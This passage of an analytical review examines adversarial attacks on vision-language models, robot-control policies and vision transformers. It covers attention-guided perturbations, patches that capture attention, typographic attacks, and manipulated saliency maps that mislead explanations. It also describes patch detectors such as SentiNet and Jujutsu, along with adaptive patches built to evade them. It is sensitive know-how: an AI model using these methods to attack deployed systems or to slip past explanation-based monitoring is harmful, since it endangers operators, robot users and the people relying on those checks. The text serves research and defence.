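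$$1+\frac{\Delta}{1-m}$$

so tokens that had more attention gain more. The published averages imply that $m$ is about 0.39 and $\Delta$ about 0.20, which gives a factor of 1.32. In fact, attention rose by a factor of 1.43 in the next-brightest regions and 1.28 in the rest of the image, so the formula is roughly right. But it predicts where attention moves, not where an attack does the most harm.

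### High-attention, random and low-attention regions

SAGA has ten stages. The first alters regions with high attention, each covering a tenth of the image. The regions grow at every stage until they cover the whole image in the last. As a control, Kwak and colleagues chose random regions or regions with low attention. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR). An attack succeeds if another language model rates the similarity between the target's description and the attacker's text above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

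| Regions chosen | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| High attention | 49% | 47% |
| Random | 47.2% | 45% |
| Low attention | 46.2% | 43% |

The researchers give no separate sample size for this comparison. If they used the 1,000 image-text pairs from their main experiments, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two independent rates would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. High attention would then beat random choice by less than one standard error of the difference on both targets, and low attention by 1.3 standard errors on Gemini and 1.8 on Qwen.

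Using the same photographs in each condition would make the comparison more precise. Even then, if two conditions had different outcomes for one photograph in five, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, too large to rule out chance as the reason for the advantage over random choice. The ranking is the same on both targets, but both probably received the same attacked images, which would make this weak confirmation. High attention probably helps a little, but these figures do not establish that it beats random choice.

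The widening schedule may hide a larger effect. Two regions that each cover 70 per cent of an image must overlap on at least 40 per cent of it, so if the controls widen in the same way, the three conditions become more alike as the attack proceeds. The comparison then measures the benefit of starting in a high-attention region rather than of attacking only there. For the same reason, the 46.2 per cent success rate with low-attention regions does not show that adding noise only to the background would be enough.

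An earlier version of the paper, *When and Where to Attack?*, used a less suitable control. It compared SAGA with FOA-Attack, an existing method that crops the image at random but lacks SAGA's stages. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, FOA-Attack succeeded on 35 per cent of images, SAGA with low-attention regions on 46.2 per cent, and SAGA with high-attention regions on 51.8 per cent. SAGA therefore kept two-thirds of its advantage over FOA-Attack when it targeted the regions with the lowest attention. The main attack's success rate on this target differs by 2.8 points between the two versions of the paper, which is more than the gap between high-attention and random regions in the current version.

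The order in which regions were attacked mattered more than which regions were chosen. When Kwak and colleagues attacked the same high-attention regions in reverse order, the average attack success rate fell from 0.49 to 0.40. The reversed attack starts with the whole image and ends with the smallest regions, so it changes the order of size as well as attention. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from attacking small regions first, wherever they are.

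The comparison of layers is more favourable to attention. Layer 4 of Qwen3-VL-8B correlated less with sensitivity than layer 29, and using the layer 4 map instead lowered the ASR from 0.63 to 0.58 on Qwen3-VL-235B and from 0.41 to 0.36 on GPT-5 mini. With 1,000 images, each drop would be about 2.3 standard errors. A map from a well-chosen layer therefore seems to contain some useful information, although the researchers did not compare it with random regions on these two targets.

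That information may not be specific to the model under attack. For an attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention from that model's own family gave an ASR of 0.69 or 0.71, and attention from Qwen3-VL-8B gave 0.67. Kwak and colleagues infer that attention captures weaknesses that different models share. But it might only mark the main objects in the photograph, which are in the same place whichever model is used. A segmentation map would test this, as it did for PatchMap.

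*Understanding and Enhancing Encoder-based Adversarial Transferability against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that any such overlap is limited. It tests eight VLMs and gives two reasons why attacks transfer poorly between them: different models attend to different regions, and a single model spreads information about one object over several overlapping tokens. Because of this redundancy, disturbing the most salient token may leave much the same information intact in other tokens.

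The two-point advantage of high-attention regions was much smaller than the differences between target models and between judges. SAGA succeeded on 41 per cent of images with GPT-5 mini but only 12 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model tested. For the same attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ASR was 49 per cent with the original judge, 36 per cent with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and 26 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

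### Weighting tokens by attention

*PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs access only to the vision encoder, which many VLMs share. The attack changes pixels to move the encoder's output for each visual token away from its original value, and it gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention.

They first checked whether attention identifies the tokens that matter for the model's performance. When they discarded some of the visual tokens, the model performed better if they kept the tokens with the most attention than if they kept random ones. They then tested each part of the attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a perturbation budget of 4/255, using 500 samples per task. The table shows the percentage by which the attack reduced the model's score on two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks.

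| Version of the attack | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 93.8 | 91.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 |
| With attention weights | 93.7 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 50.9 |
| With a guiding direction | 95.5 | 94.8 | 76.3 | 52.2 |
| With both | 95.3 | 94.7 | 76.6 | 54.2 |

The guiding direction, which pushes the encoder's output towards that of very different images, increased the average reduction in scores by 3.0 points. Attention weights alone increased it by 0.65 points, with a gain of more than one point only on VQAv2. Captioning scores were already close to zero and had little room to fall further, but TextVQA scores had plenty of room and attention did not help there.

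The weighting was mild. At the chosen setting, a token with 5 per cent of the attention counted only about two and a half times as much as an average token. Mei and colleagues found that stronger weighting made the attack less effective because it concentrated on too few tokens. Attention can therefore identify tokens that the model needs and still be a poor guide to which ones to attack.

Recomputing the attention partway through the attack helped more. In a longer run, it raised the average reduction from 81.8 to 83.7 per cent, with most of the gain coming from TextVQA. But the recomputed map describes a partly altered image, so this improvement is not evidence that attention on the clean image predicts vulnerability. The researchers also did not try random weights or shuffle the attention weights among tokens, which would have shown whether the small gains depend on the map.

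### Attacks on robot policies

*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacked OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The model ran in a simulator on four groups of ten tasks, with 50 attempts per task. Without an attack, the robot failed 23.5 per cent of the time. The table gives the failure rate under two perturbation budgets.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
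|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Optimised noise, no guidance | 39.2% | 90.7% |
| Weighted by attention | 47.4% | 92.4% |
| Only the top-ranked image patches | 39.1% | 91.4% |

The random noise shows that the optimisation matters, but it covers the whole image and so is not a random-placement control.

Attention weighting increased the failure rate by 1.7 points at 4/255 and by 8.2 points at 2/255. The larger gain is more than five standard errors if each rate comes from 2,000 independent attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (Some of the published rates for single groups, such as 98.5 per cent, are impossible with exactly 500 attempts, so the actual number may have been different.)

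But the method as published can't produce this gain. The attack moves each pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient $g_p$. Multiplying the gradient by a positive attention value $A_p$ does not change its sign:

$$\operatorname{sign}(A_p\,g_p)=\operatorname{sign}(g_p)\qquad\text{if } A_p>0$$

The weighted and unguided attacks should therefore take identical steps from the same starting point. Enlarging the attention map to the image's size could create a few negative values near sharp peaks, but these would reverse the step at those pixels and should weaken the attack. The researchers' code may differ from the formula, for instance by applying the weights after taking the sign. Until someone finds the cause of the 8-point gain, it is not good evidence that attention helps guide attacks.

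Restricting the attack to the top-ranked image patches changes the step, because it sets the gradient to zero everywhere else. When Zhang and colleagues altered less than 10 per cent of the patches, chosen this way, the robot failed about as often as when they altered the whole image. This is striking, especially at 2/255, where the failure rate had plenty of room to fall or rise. To first order, leaving out nine-tenths of the image must weaken the attack unless nearly all of its effect comes from the remaining tenth.

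Attention may have found almost all the sensitive patches, or disturbing any tenth of the image may be enough to confuse the robot. The same attack on a random tenth would distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report one. Its example maps mostly highlight the robot's arm, so always attacking the arm would be another useful control, to show whether attention provides any information beyond the arm's location.

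### Ranking regions by masking

HardPatch, the attack in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses masking instead of attention to choose which parts of an image to alter. The attacker sees only the model's text output. They divide the image into 49 regions, black out one at a time, and rank the regions by how much the meaning of the text changes. They then alter up to four regions, starting with the highest-ranked, to push the output towards a text of their choice.

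In the control, the attack altered up to four regions in random order. The paper reports how similar the model's output was to the target text "Unknown", not how often the attack succeeded. The table shows the published scores for COCO photographs, averaged over four VLMs and three tasks.

| Regions altered, at most | Average similarity to target text |
|---|---|
| None | 0.453 |
| Four, in random order | 0.702 |
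| One, ranked by masking | 0.655 |
| Two, ranked by masking | 0.745 |
| Three, ranked by masking | 0.814 |
| Four, ranked by masking | 0.845 |

Ranking regions by masking raised the score by 0.143 compared with random order, and the gain was between 0.128 and 0.153 in all twelve combinations of model and task. Two regions chosen by ranking raised the score more than four random ones. The benefit of ranking might be even larger, because the attack stops adding regions once the similarity exceeds 0.8. Still, random placement alone achieved almost two-thirds of the increase over the unaltered image.

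Ai and colleagues also checked whether the attack worked merely by hiding important parts of the image. When they masked regions with black squares and added no optimised noise, the similarity to the target text was only 0.46 to 0.48, compared with 0.84 to 0.87 for the full attack. Hiding parts of the image therefore does not explain the result, although other ways of covering a region might have different effects. Most studies of adversarial patches lack this control.

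Masking might be a better guide than the attention maps in SAGA for several reasons. It tests the target model itself, uses the model's output and measures the effect of a large change. HardPatch also has a weaker optimiser than attacks that can use gradients, so it may depend more on a good position. The comparison does not isolate any of these causes, and similarity scores can't be compared directly with SAGA's success rates.

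The ranking takes 49 runs of the model, one per region, which also affects how fair the control is. Ai and colleagues say that a whole attack typically takes 100 to 300 runs, but the settings they list imply up to 20,000 runs for each region altered. If the lower figure is right, the ranking uses a large part of the total, and the random version should get those 49 runs to improve its noise. If the higher figure is right, 49 runs are negligible. Ai and colleagues do not explain the difference or say whether both versions had the same total number of runs.

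The perturbation budget is also unclear. The paper describes replacing a region with noise, as an adversarial patch would, but gives a limit of 16/255 for most experiments, which would allow only faint changes. It is therefore unclear whether the ranking helped a patch attack or a faint perturbation. Ai and colleagues also do not test the lowest-ranked regions or state how many images they used in the comparison. They acknowledge that masking one region at a time misses interactions between regions, such as the two interchangeable halves of the bus.

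An attacker can also choose which output words to target. *Few Tokens Matter* concentrates the attack on the roughly 20 per cent of generated tokens where the model is least certain, and finds that these tokens have a disproportionate influence on the rest of the text. Uncertainty is a plausible guide because the model's choice of token is easier to change when the top candidates have similar scores. An attention map does not show how close those scores are.

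### From a correlation to a practical gain

Attention can correlate with sensitivity and still be of little use to an attacker. Suppose the two have a joint normal distribution across the regions of an image, with correlation $r$. The expected sensitivity of the region with the most attention is then above average by $r$ times as much as that of the most sensitive region. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.3, an attacker who follows attention can expect to gain 0.56 standard deviations of sensitivity over the average region, compared with 1.87 for one who knows the most sensitive region.

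This is the same kind of share as $G$, but for one small step instead of a complete attack. Over many steps, the noise spreads, sensitivities change, and an attack that started in a poor region can catch up. A stronger effect on the objective also changes the ASR only for images close to the threshold. With SAGA on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ASR was 72 per cent when success required a similarity above 0.3 and 37 per cent when it required more than 0.7. Around the usual threshold, raising every image's similarity by 0.02 would therefore add about 1.8 points, as much as the whole advantage of high-attention regions over random ones.

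Other changes to the same attacks often had a larger effect than the map:

| Attack | Gain from using the map | Gain from another change |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 1.8 to 2 points, compared with random regions | 6 points from using three regions per stage instead of one |
| PA-Attack | 0.65 points, compared with equal weights | 3.0 points from the guiding direction |
| ADVLA at 4/255 | 1.7 points, compared with no guidance | about 9 points from five optimisation steps instead of four |
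| HardPatch | 0.143 in similarity, compared with random order | 0.100 from altering four regions instead of two |

Only HardPatch gained more from its map than from the other change, and it builds that map by masking. The gain from attention is small in two of the other three and unexplained in ADVLA.

Even a small gain can justify using an attention map to guide an attack. Computing the map takes one run of an open model, which adds almost no computation to an attack that already needs hundreds of optimisation steps. A defender needs much stronger evidence, because protecting only the high-attention regions is safe only if attacks on the low-attention regions fail. SAGA does not test this, since its noise eventually covers the whole image. Restricting ADVLA's attack to the image patches with the least attention would test it directly.

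## Attacks that move the map

The placement experiments mostly used a map of the clean image to decide where to attack. But changing the image can change the map. Some attacks draw the model's attention to the altered region, while others change the map without changing the answer.

### Capturing attention

A token with little attention in the clean image can take most of it if an attacker raises its logit far enough. In the three-token example, this increased the pavement's attention weight from 0.04 to 0.84. Lovisotto and colleagues built an attack on this effect and called it Attention-Fool. The attacker takes the token $i^*$ under the adversarial patch and maximises its average logit over all $n$ queries in a head:

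$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j\cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Ordinary gradient attacks miss this route because the softmax is nearly flat, so the researchers used the logits instead. A plain average over heads would reward small shifts everywhere, so they combined the heads with a smooth maximum, which rewards capturing a few heads completely. They then added this objective to the usual one of causing a wrong answer.

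The researchers pasted a 16×16-pixel adversarial patch into the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, without using a map to choose the position. The table shows the percentage of photographs each model still classified correctly. The attention objective here targets the query of the class token, the token these transformers use to classify an image.

| Model and image width | Clean | Ordinary attack | With attention objective |
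|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50, 224 pixels | 80.6 | 49.0 | not applicable |

On larger images, the attention objective helped a lot against ViT-B but hardly at all against DeiT-B. The ordinary attack was already strong, so the corner was a weak point even without the attention objective.

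Experiments on DETR, a transformer that detects objects, provide clearer evidence that capturing attention can cause errors. Researchers put an adversarial patch covering less than 0.64 per cent of the image near the top left corner to try to make DETR miss objects elsewhere. With a ResNet-101 backbone, DETR's detection score (mean average precision, out of 100) fell from 54.4 to 31.8 under an ordinary attack. It fell to 2.1 under an attack designed only to capture attention in the first transformer layer, without regard to the model's output. Across four versions of DETR and three patch sizes, the attention-only attack did more damage than the ordinary one in nine of twelve cases.

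### Where attention goes after an attack

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compared DeiT transformers with ResNets of similar size trained in the same way. Replacing one image patch with optimised noise fooled DeiT-small on 61.5 per cent of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6 per cent. Replacing two patches raised these rates to 95.4 and 59.3 per cent. In example maps made with attention rollout, DeiT's attention moved to the attacked patch.

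Natural corruptions had the opposite effect. When Gu and colleagues applied them to some image patches, DeiT attended less to those patches, so attention does not simply go to whatever looks unusual. With 96 of the 196 patches corrupted, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4 per cent of images, compared with 18.2 per cent for ResNet-50.

The researchers also attacked every position in turn. On DeiT-tiny, the success rate was similar everywhere, even in photographs with the main object in the centre. On ResNet-18, attacks near the centre worked best, even when the main object was in a corner. In both cases, a map that marked the main object would have been a poor guide to the weakest position.

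Gradient maps of the attacked images were less informative than the attention maps. On DeiT-small, the attacked patch received about 2 per cent of the total gradient, roughly four times its share of the image area, but it contained the highest value in only 8 to 10 per cent of cases. Perhaps the attack had already pushed those pixels so far that further small changes made little difference.

To make attention harder to capture, Gu and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1:

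$$a_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_m \exp(z_m/T)}$$

Smoothing spreads attention more evenly. In the three-token example, setting $T=2$ reduces the pavement's weight after the attack from 0.84 to 0.63, so the output drops to −3.0 instead of −4.2. An attacker could restore the weight to 0.84 by raising the pavement's logit by 7.3 instead of 5, so smoothing makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. In the experiments, smoothing made the transformers more robust at several temperatures and rarely reduced their accuracy on clean images.

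This improvement suggests that attention is part of the cause. So does a comparison with Mixer, a model that also cuts images into patches but has no attention. The attack fooled Mixer on 31.4 per cent of images, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50.

### Robot policies

In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) attacked robot policies with EDPA, an adversarial patch that covers about 5 per cent of the camera image. The attacker needs access only to the policy's encoders, and optimises the patch to change the visual tokens and how well they match the instruction. The objective has no attention term.

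The table shows how often the robot failed, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks. OpenVLA uses one camera. The other two policies each use two cameras, and the researchers put a separate adversarial patch in each view.

| Robot policy | No patch | Random noise patch | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

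To see how the patch changed attention, Xu and colleagues kept it in the top left corner and averaged OpenVLA's attention over all heads. In the clean examples, the words of the instruction attended to the robot arm and other relevant objects. With EDPA, attention concentrated on the corner in both the first and last layers. The attention map therefore showed the location of the attack only after the patch was added.

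A random noise patch in the same corner left first-layer attention largely unchanged. But random noise patches nearly doubled OpenVLA's failure rate, so a robot can apparently fail without a large shift in attention. The comparison is indirect because the attention maps are examples with the patch in the corner, and the failure rates may come from patches in other positions.

The clean map may still have given a clue to what a successful adversarial patch would look like. It highlighted the robot arm, and the patches developed shapes that resembled one. Xu and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder relies too heavily on the arm's appearance because the arm is in almost every training image. If so, the map showed what a patch should resemble, but not where an attacker should place it.

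Retraining the vision encoder on attacked images reduced OpenVLA's average failure rate under EDPA from 100 to 65.8 per cent, and changed it little when there was no attack. The retraining did not directly alter the language model's attention layers, so attention may have moved to the corner partly because the encoder was sending the language model misleading tokens.

### Is capturing attention necessary?

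In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed one adversarial patch to work on robot policies the attacker cannot inspect. They optimised it on OpenVLA at random positions and tested it at positions chosen to avoid covering objects. On a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four task groups, the patch raised the failure rate from 1.75 to 94.25 per cent. On π0, which has a very different design and training, the patch raised the rate only from 8 to 14 per cent.

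One part of the objective rewards the patch for attracting more attention than it would on the clean image and penalises extra attention elsewhere. Another pushes the visual tokens away from their original values. Lu and colleagues removed each part in turn, using a version of the patch optimised on a policy trained with real robot data:

| Version of the attack | Failure rate on OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|
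| No attack | 3.0% |
| Full attack | 38.5% |
| Without the attention part | 37.5% |
| Without the part that changes visual tokens | 14.25% |

Each rate comes from 400 attempts, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Changing the visual tokens was essential, but rewarding the capture of attention added little or nothing.

Attention may still have mattered. EDPA's patch drew attention without being rewarded for it, and Lu and colleagues' patch might do the same. Measuring attention on their patch with and without the reward would show whether it draws attention as a side effect of changing the tokens. Researchers could also test whether that attention caused the failures by holding the attention weights at their clean values while the attacked tokens pass through the model.

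### Text in the image

A typographic attack adds misleading words to a scene, such as the sign reading "this bus is green". In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on typographic attacks and other difficult images. For the typographic attacks, they used photographs of objects with misleading labels stuck to them and images with words added digitally. They made heatmaps with a gradient relevancy method.

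The heatmaps moved from the object to the text, as faithful maps should when the text changes the answer. The shift was strongest in CLIP, where the text dominated the map even when it was unrelated to the object. It was weaker in BLIP2 and SigLIP2, which seemed to use the text mainly when the object was hard to recognise. A version of CLIP trained to resist faint noise had smoother maps, but still correctly classified only 31.6 per cent of the photographs with misleading labels.

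These maps are only examples, so Jia and colleagues also masked CLIP's attention heads one at a time. Some heads responded strongly to text, and masking a single head sometimes changed accuracy by more than 15 per cent. This links particular heads to CLIP's answers more directly than a heatmap can.

### An attack that the changed map does not mark

An attacked image's map does not always highlight the altered pixels. In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed only the pixels in a thin X covering about 1 per cent of each image, which reduced one CLIP model's accuracy from 97 to 30 per cent. In the example Grad-CAM maps, the bright area on the object spread out or moved to the background, but did not trace the X.

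The changes affected how the model processed other parts of the image, so the map showed that something had changed but not where. Attention capture may be typical of compact adversarial patches, which greatly change one or a few tokens. A thin line, by contrast, crosses many image patches and changes only a small part of each, so detectors that look for a single bright region could miss it.

### Changing the map but not the answer

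Other attacks try to change the explanation while keeping the model's output the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that imperceptible changes to an image could substantially alter its saliency map without affecting the prediction. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker could choose what the new map looks like. In one example, the map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

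Dombrowski and colleagues related this to the geometry of neural networks and derived an upper limit on how much an explanation can change. In the simplest case, the explanation is the gradient of the output, which is perpendicular to the surface formed by all images that give the same output. An attacker who moves an image along this surface keeps the output constant, but the gradient changes direction where the surface bends.

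Suppose an image has only two pixels and the surface is a circle of radius 0.01. Moving a quarter of the way around the circle changes the image by a distance of about 0.014 and turns the gradient by 90 degrees. A map that marked only the first pixel would then mark only the second. An attacker can move the map with a smaller change to the image when the surface bends more sharply.

The new gradient is still correct for the altered image. It shows which pixels now most influence the output under tiny further changes, so the vulnerability map $V$ for those changes has moved too. The manipulation misleads anyone who treats the map as a stable description of the evidence for the answer.

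An attacker can also manipulate the model instead of the image. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, trained models so that methods including Grad-CAM produced misleading maps. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains theoretically why this is possible. Realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible images, so holding a model's output fixed on that part does not constrain its derivatives in directions perpendicular to it.

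For example, suppose every realistic image has $y=0$, and the model computes

$$f(x,y)=x+cy$$

The value of $c$ doesn't affect the output on any realistic image, but the gradient is $(1,c)$. If $c$ is 100, the map mostly highlights $y$, although $y$ never affects an ordinary answer. An attacker, however, can raise the output by 1 by raising $y$ by 0.01. A gradient map can thus correctly show where the model is susceptible to noise while misrepresenting the evidence it uses in ordinary images.

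### X-Shift

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, applied this kind of attack to CLIP. The heatmap they target shows how similar each image patch's vector is to a text's vector. Their attack, X-Shift, adds faint noise to the image that should move the heatmap towards a text chosen by the attacker, such as "ground", while CLIP still classifies the image as "bench".

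The measure of the attack's effect is the overlap between the sets of highest-ranked image patches before and after it, calculated as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A value of 1 means that the top patches stayed the same.

| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Flickr30k | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

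The abstract describes consistent degradation, but the size of the effect varied widely. If both sets of top patches are the same size, an overlap of 0.45 means that 62 per cent of the original patches remained, and an overlap of 0.87 means that 93 per cent did. On Flickr30k, the attack left most of the highlighted area in place.

A softer measure, which compares the whole map instead of only its top patches, stayed above 0.98 in every test of whether the attack transferred between CLIP models. Many patches may have had similar scores, so small changes could reorder them. The softer measure also depends on how strongly it emphasises differences between scores, so a high value alone does not show that the map looked the same.

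Babadi and Karimipour also tested versions of the attack with parts of the objective removed. They say that the map barely moved without the part designed to move it. But in their published figures, the map moved more without that part, with an overlap of 0.72 compared with 0.79 for the full attack. If the figures are right, the noise may have disturbed the map without steering it as intended. The paper does not include a test with random noise of the same strength, which would be a useful control.

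The evidence that CLIP's answers stayed the same is also weaker than it looks. On ImageNet, the largest change in any class probability was 0.004 for two of the models. A change that small may still be enough to alter an answer, because in a separate comparison, ordinary attacks that did change CLIP's answer altered probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. The datasets differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. A count of unchanged answers would be more convincing than the size of the probability changes.

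### Why the answer can stay the same

If an attack moves the map but not the answer, the map may never have shown what produced the answer. This is plausible for X-Shift. CLIP compares the text with a summary vector for the whole image, called the CLS token, but the heatmap uses the vectors of individual image patches. In a standard CLIP transformer, the last layer's patch vectors do not feed into the CLS token. The map was also measured for the attacker's text, "ground", while the answer is "bench", so an attack could change that map without affecting the evidence for "bench".

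Another explanation is that the attack changed how the model reached the same answer. In the earlier example, each half of the bus added 5 to the lead of "red" over "green". If an attack reduced the front's contribution to 1, the probability of "red" would still be 0.998. A faithful map would move towards the rear of the bus even though the answer had not changed.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would first need a map for the answer the model actually gave. They could then run deletion tests on the regions that the map marked before and after the attack. If the old region had no special effect even in the clean image, the map was not identifying necessary evidence in the first place. If it did, repeating the test on the attacked image would give these results:

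| What the attack changed | Hiding the old region | Hiding the new region |
|---|---|---|
| Only the map | Strong effect | Little effect |
| The evidence the model uses | Little effect | Strong effect |

Hiding a region also removes the attacker's noise there, so a further control should restore the region's original pixels. The two regions may also contain redundant evidence, so researchers would need to hide both at once as well.

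Heo, Joo and Moon recognised the same ambiguity in manipulated models. They used a deletion curve, which tracks the model's output as more of the highest-ranked regions are removed, to check whether their training had changed the model's reasoning as well as its maps.

For X-Shift, example maps made with other methods suggest that the first explanation may be incomplete. Maps from RISE, which runs the model on masked images, also shifted. If those maps explained the original answer, the attack may have changed what the answer depended on, not only the patch vectors. But Babadi and Karimipour describe the RISE maps as diffuse even on clean images, and they did not run the deletion tests that could settle this.

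## Using maps to detect attacks

A defender usually sees an image only after an attacker has had the chance to alter it, so any alteration is already present when the defender computes a map. If a sticker changed the model's answer, a faithful map should highlight it. But maps of ordinary images also have bright regions, so a detector needs a further step to distinguish a sticker from an ordinary object, such as a bus.

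### SentiNet

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector for universal adversarial patches, which an attacker designs once and can paste into any image. It works in four steps:

1. Classify the image. Then cut it into segments, classify each segment, and note the two most confident answers that differ from the answer for the whole image.
2. Compute a Grad-CAM map for the whole image's answer and keep the area where it exceeds 15 per cent of its maximum. Make further candidate regions by subtracting the maps for the two other answers, which removes areas that belong to ordinary objects.
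3. Paste each candidate region onto 100 clean images and count how many of them now get the suspect image's answer.
4. Fill the same region with random noise, paste that onto the clean images, and record the classifier's average confidence.

The noise helps distinguish adversarial patches from large regions that change answers by hiding the objects underneath. When a region changes answers this way, noise of the same shape also lowers the classifier's confidence. An adversarial patch changes many answers, but noise in its place barely lowers confidence. To set the decision rule, Chou and colleagues used clean images to plot how often a region changed answers and how confident the classifier was with noise in its place, then fitted a curve along the outer edge of the points. The detector flags any image that lies too far beyond the curve. It needs no examples of attacks because the curve is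 fitted to clean images.

The main test used a patch that makes the classifier VGG-16 label images as "toaster". The patch covered about a quarter of the image at random positions and fooled the classifier on 338 of 400 images. SentiNet caught 333 of these (98.5 per cent) and raised a false alarm on 4.8 per cent of clean images. When the researchers filmed a printed copy of the patch beside a banana, the detection rate was 93.7 per cent and the false alarm rate was 9.8 per cent.

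A false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent is high if attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 contains an adversarial patch, only about one alarm in 50 is genuine.

### Jujutsu

*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) also pastes the suspect region elsewhere, but finds and tests it differently. It computes a SmoothGrad map and blurs it, so that a dense bright area counts for more than a single bright pixel. It then draws a box covering about 20 per cent of the image around the brightest point and pastes the contents onto the least salient part of each of two clean images, where they are unlikely to cover the main object. If the model gives both images the same answer as the suspect image, the detector raises an alarm.

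A second stage removes the contents of the box and uses a generative model to fill the gap based on the surroundings. If the answer stays the same, the contents were probably harmless, and the detector cancels the alarm.

Chen and colleagues tested patches covering 5 to 7 per cent of the image on four datasets. On average, the first stage caught 95.9 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 3.3 per cent of clean images, but on photographs of celebrities' faces it caught only 69 per cent of the smallest patches. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.7 per cent and hardly changed the detection rate. At those rates, about one alarm in eight would be genuine if one image in 1,000 contained a patch.

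Jujutsu's developers also tested SentiNet on ImageNet photographs with these smaller patches. SentiNet caught 73.0 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 7.7 per cent, while Jujutsu caught 96.9 per cent with a rate of 1.7 per cent. They attribute the missed attacks to SentiNet's subtraction step, which can delete the adversarial patch when it also appears in the map for another answer. SentiNet's detection rate therefore depends heavily on the attack and the model, although the comparison may not have used SentiNet's best settings, since the developers of a rival method ran it.

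Both detectors use the map only to choose a region, then test whether that region is malicious by pasting it onto other images. This makes them tolerant of imprecise maps, but they could miss a patch designed for a single photograph, even if the map marked it perfectly, because the patch may have no effect on other images. Jujutsu also needs the attacker to aim for a particular answer, and Chen and colleagues had very limited success when they tried to extend it to untargeted attacks.

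### Can an adversarial patch stay out of the map?

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to design an adversarial patch that changes the answer without standing out on the map. Chou and colleagues tried this adaptive attack on SentiNet and concluded that suppressing the map directly weakens the attack. At the best balance between the two goals, only about 10 per cent of attempts achieved both. Chen and colleagues found the same conflict with Jujutsu, where the attack's success rate fell from 99 per cent to an average of 4.9 per cent.

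*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers put a patch in the top left corner of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, away from the main object. With an ordinary patch, 76 per cent of the Grad-CAM map's total value fell on the patch, and the classifier gave the attacker's answer 99.98 per cent of the time. With a patch designed to stay hidden from the map, that share fell to 7 per cent, slightly less than the patch's share of the image area, and the attack still succeeded 78 per cent of the time. On two other classifiers, hidden patches succeeded on 90 and 94 per cent of images.

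The experiments differ in several ways. For SentiNet, the table gives the size and position from its main test.

| Experiment | Map | Patch designed for | Position | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | Grad-CAM | Any image | Random | About 25% |
| Jujutsu | SmoothGrad | Any image | Random | 7% |
| Subramanya and colleagues, main test | Grad-CAM | One image | Fixed corner | 8% |

A patch is easier to design for one image than for all images, but that can't fully explain the difference. Subramanya and colleagues also made universal patches for 20 target classes, using a classifier trained to produce more accurate Grad-CAM maps. No more than 4 per cent of the map's value fell on any of these patches, and 19 of the 20 succeeded on more than 84 per cent of images. Patch size and the number of classes don't explain the difference either, since Jujutsu's patches were about as small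 and one of its datasets had only ten classes.

The remaining differences are the patch's position, the type of map and the effort put into the attack. A patch that always sits in the same corner can exploit how the classifier processes that corner, while one that must work anywhere cannot. Chen and colleagues also had to limit the computation in their adaptive attack, because each step required several passes through the network. They designed each patch on only 200 images, so a more determined attacker might do better. Subramanya and colleagues measured only whether the patch stood out on the map, not whether a detector would have missed it. To isolate the effect of position, researchers could test universal patches in a fixed corner against the complete SentiNet and Jujutsu detectors.

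Until someone runs that test, the favourable results are most relevant where the attacker can't control the position, as with a sticker that a moving car's camera sees from many angles. They are less reassuring for a fixed camera over a robot's workspace.

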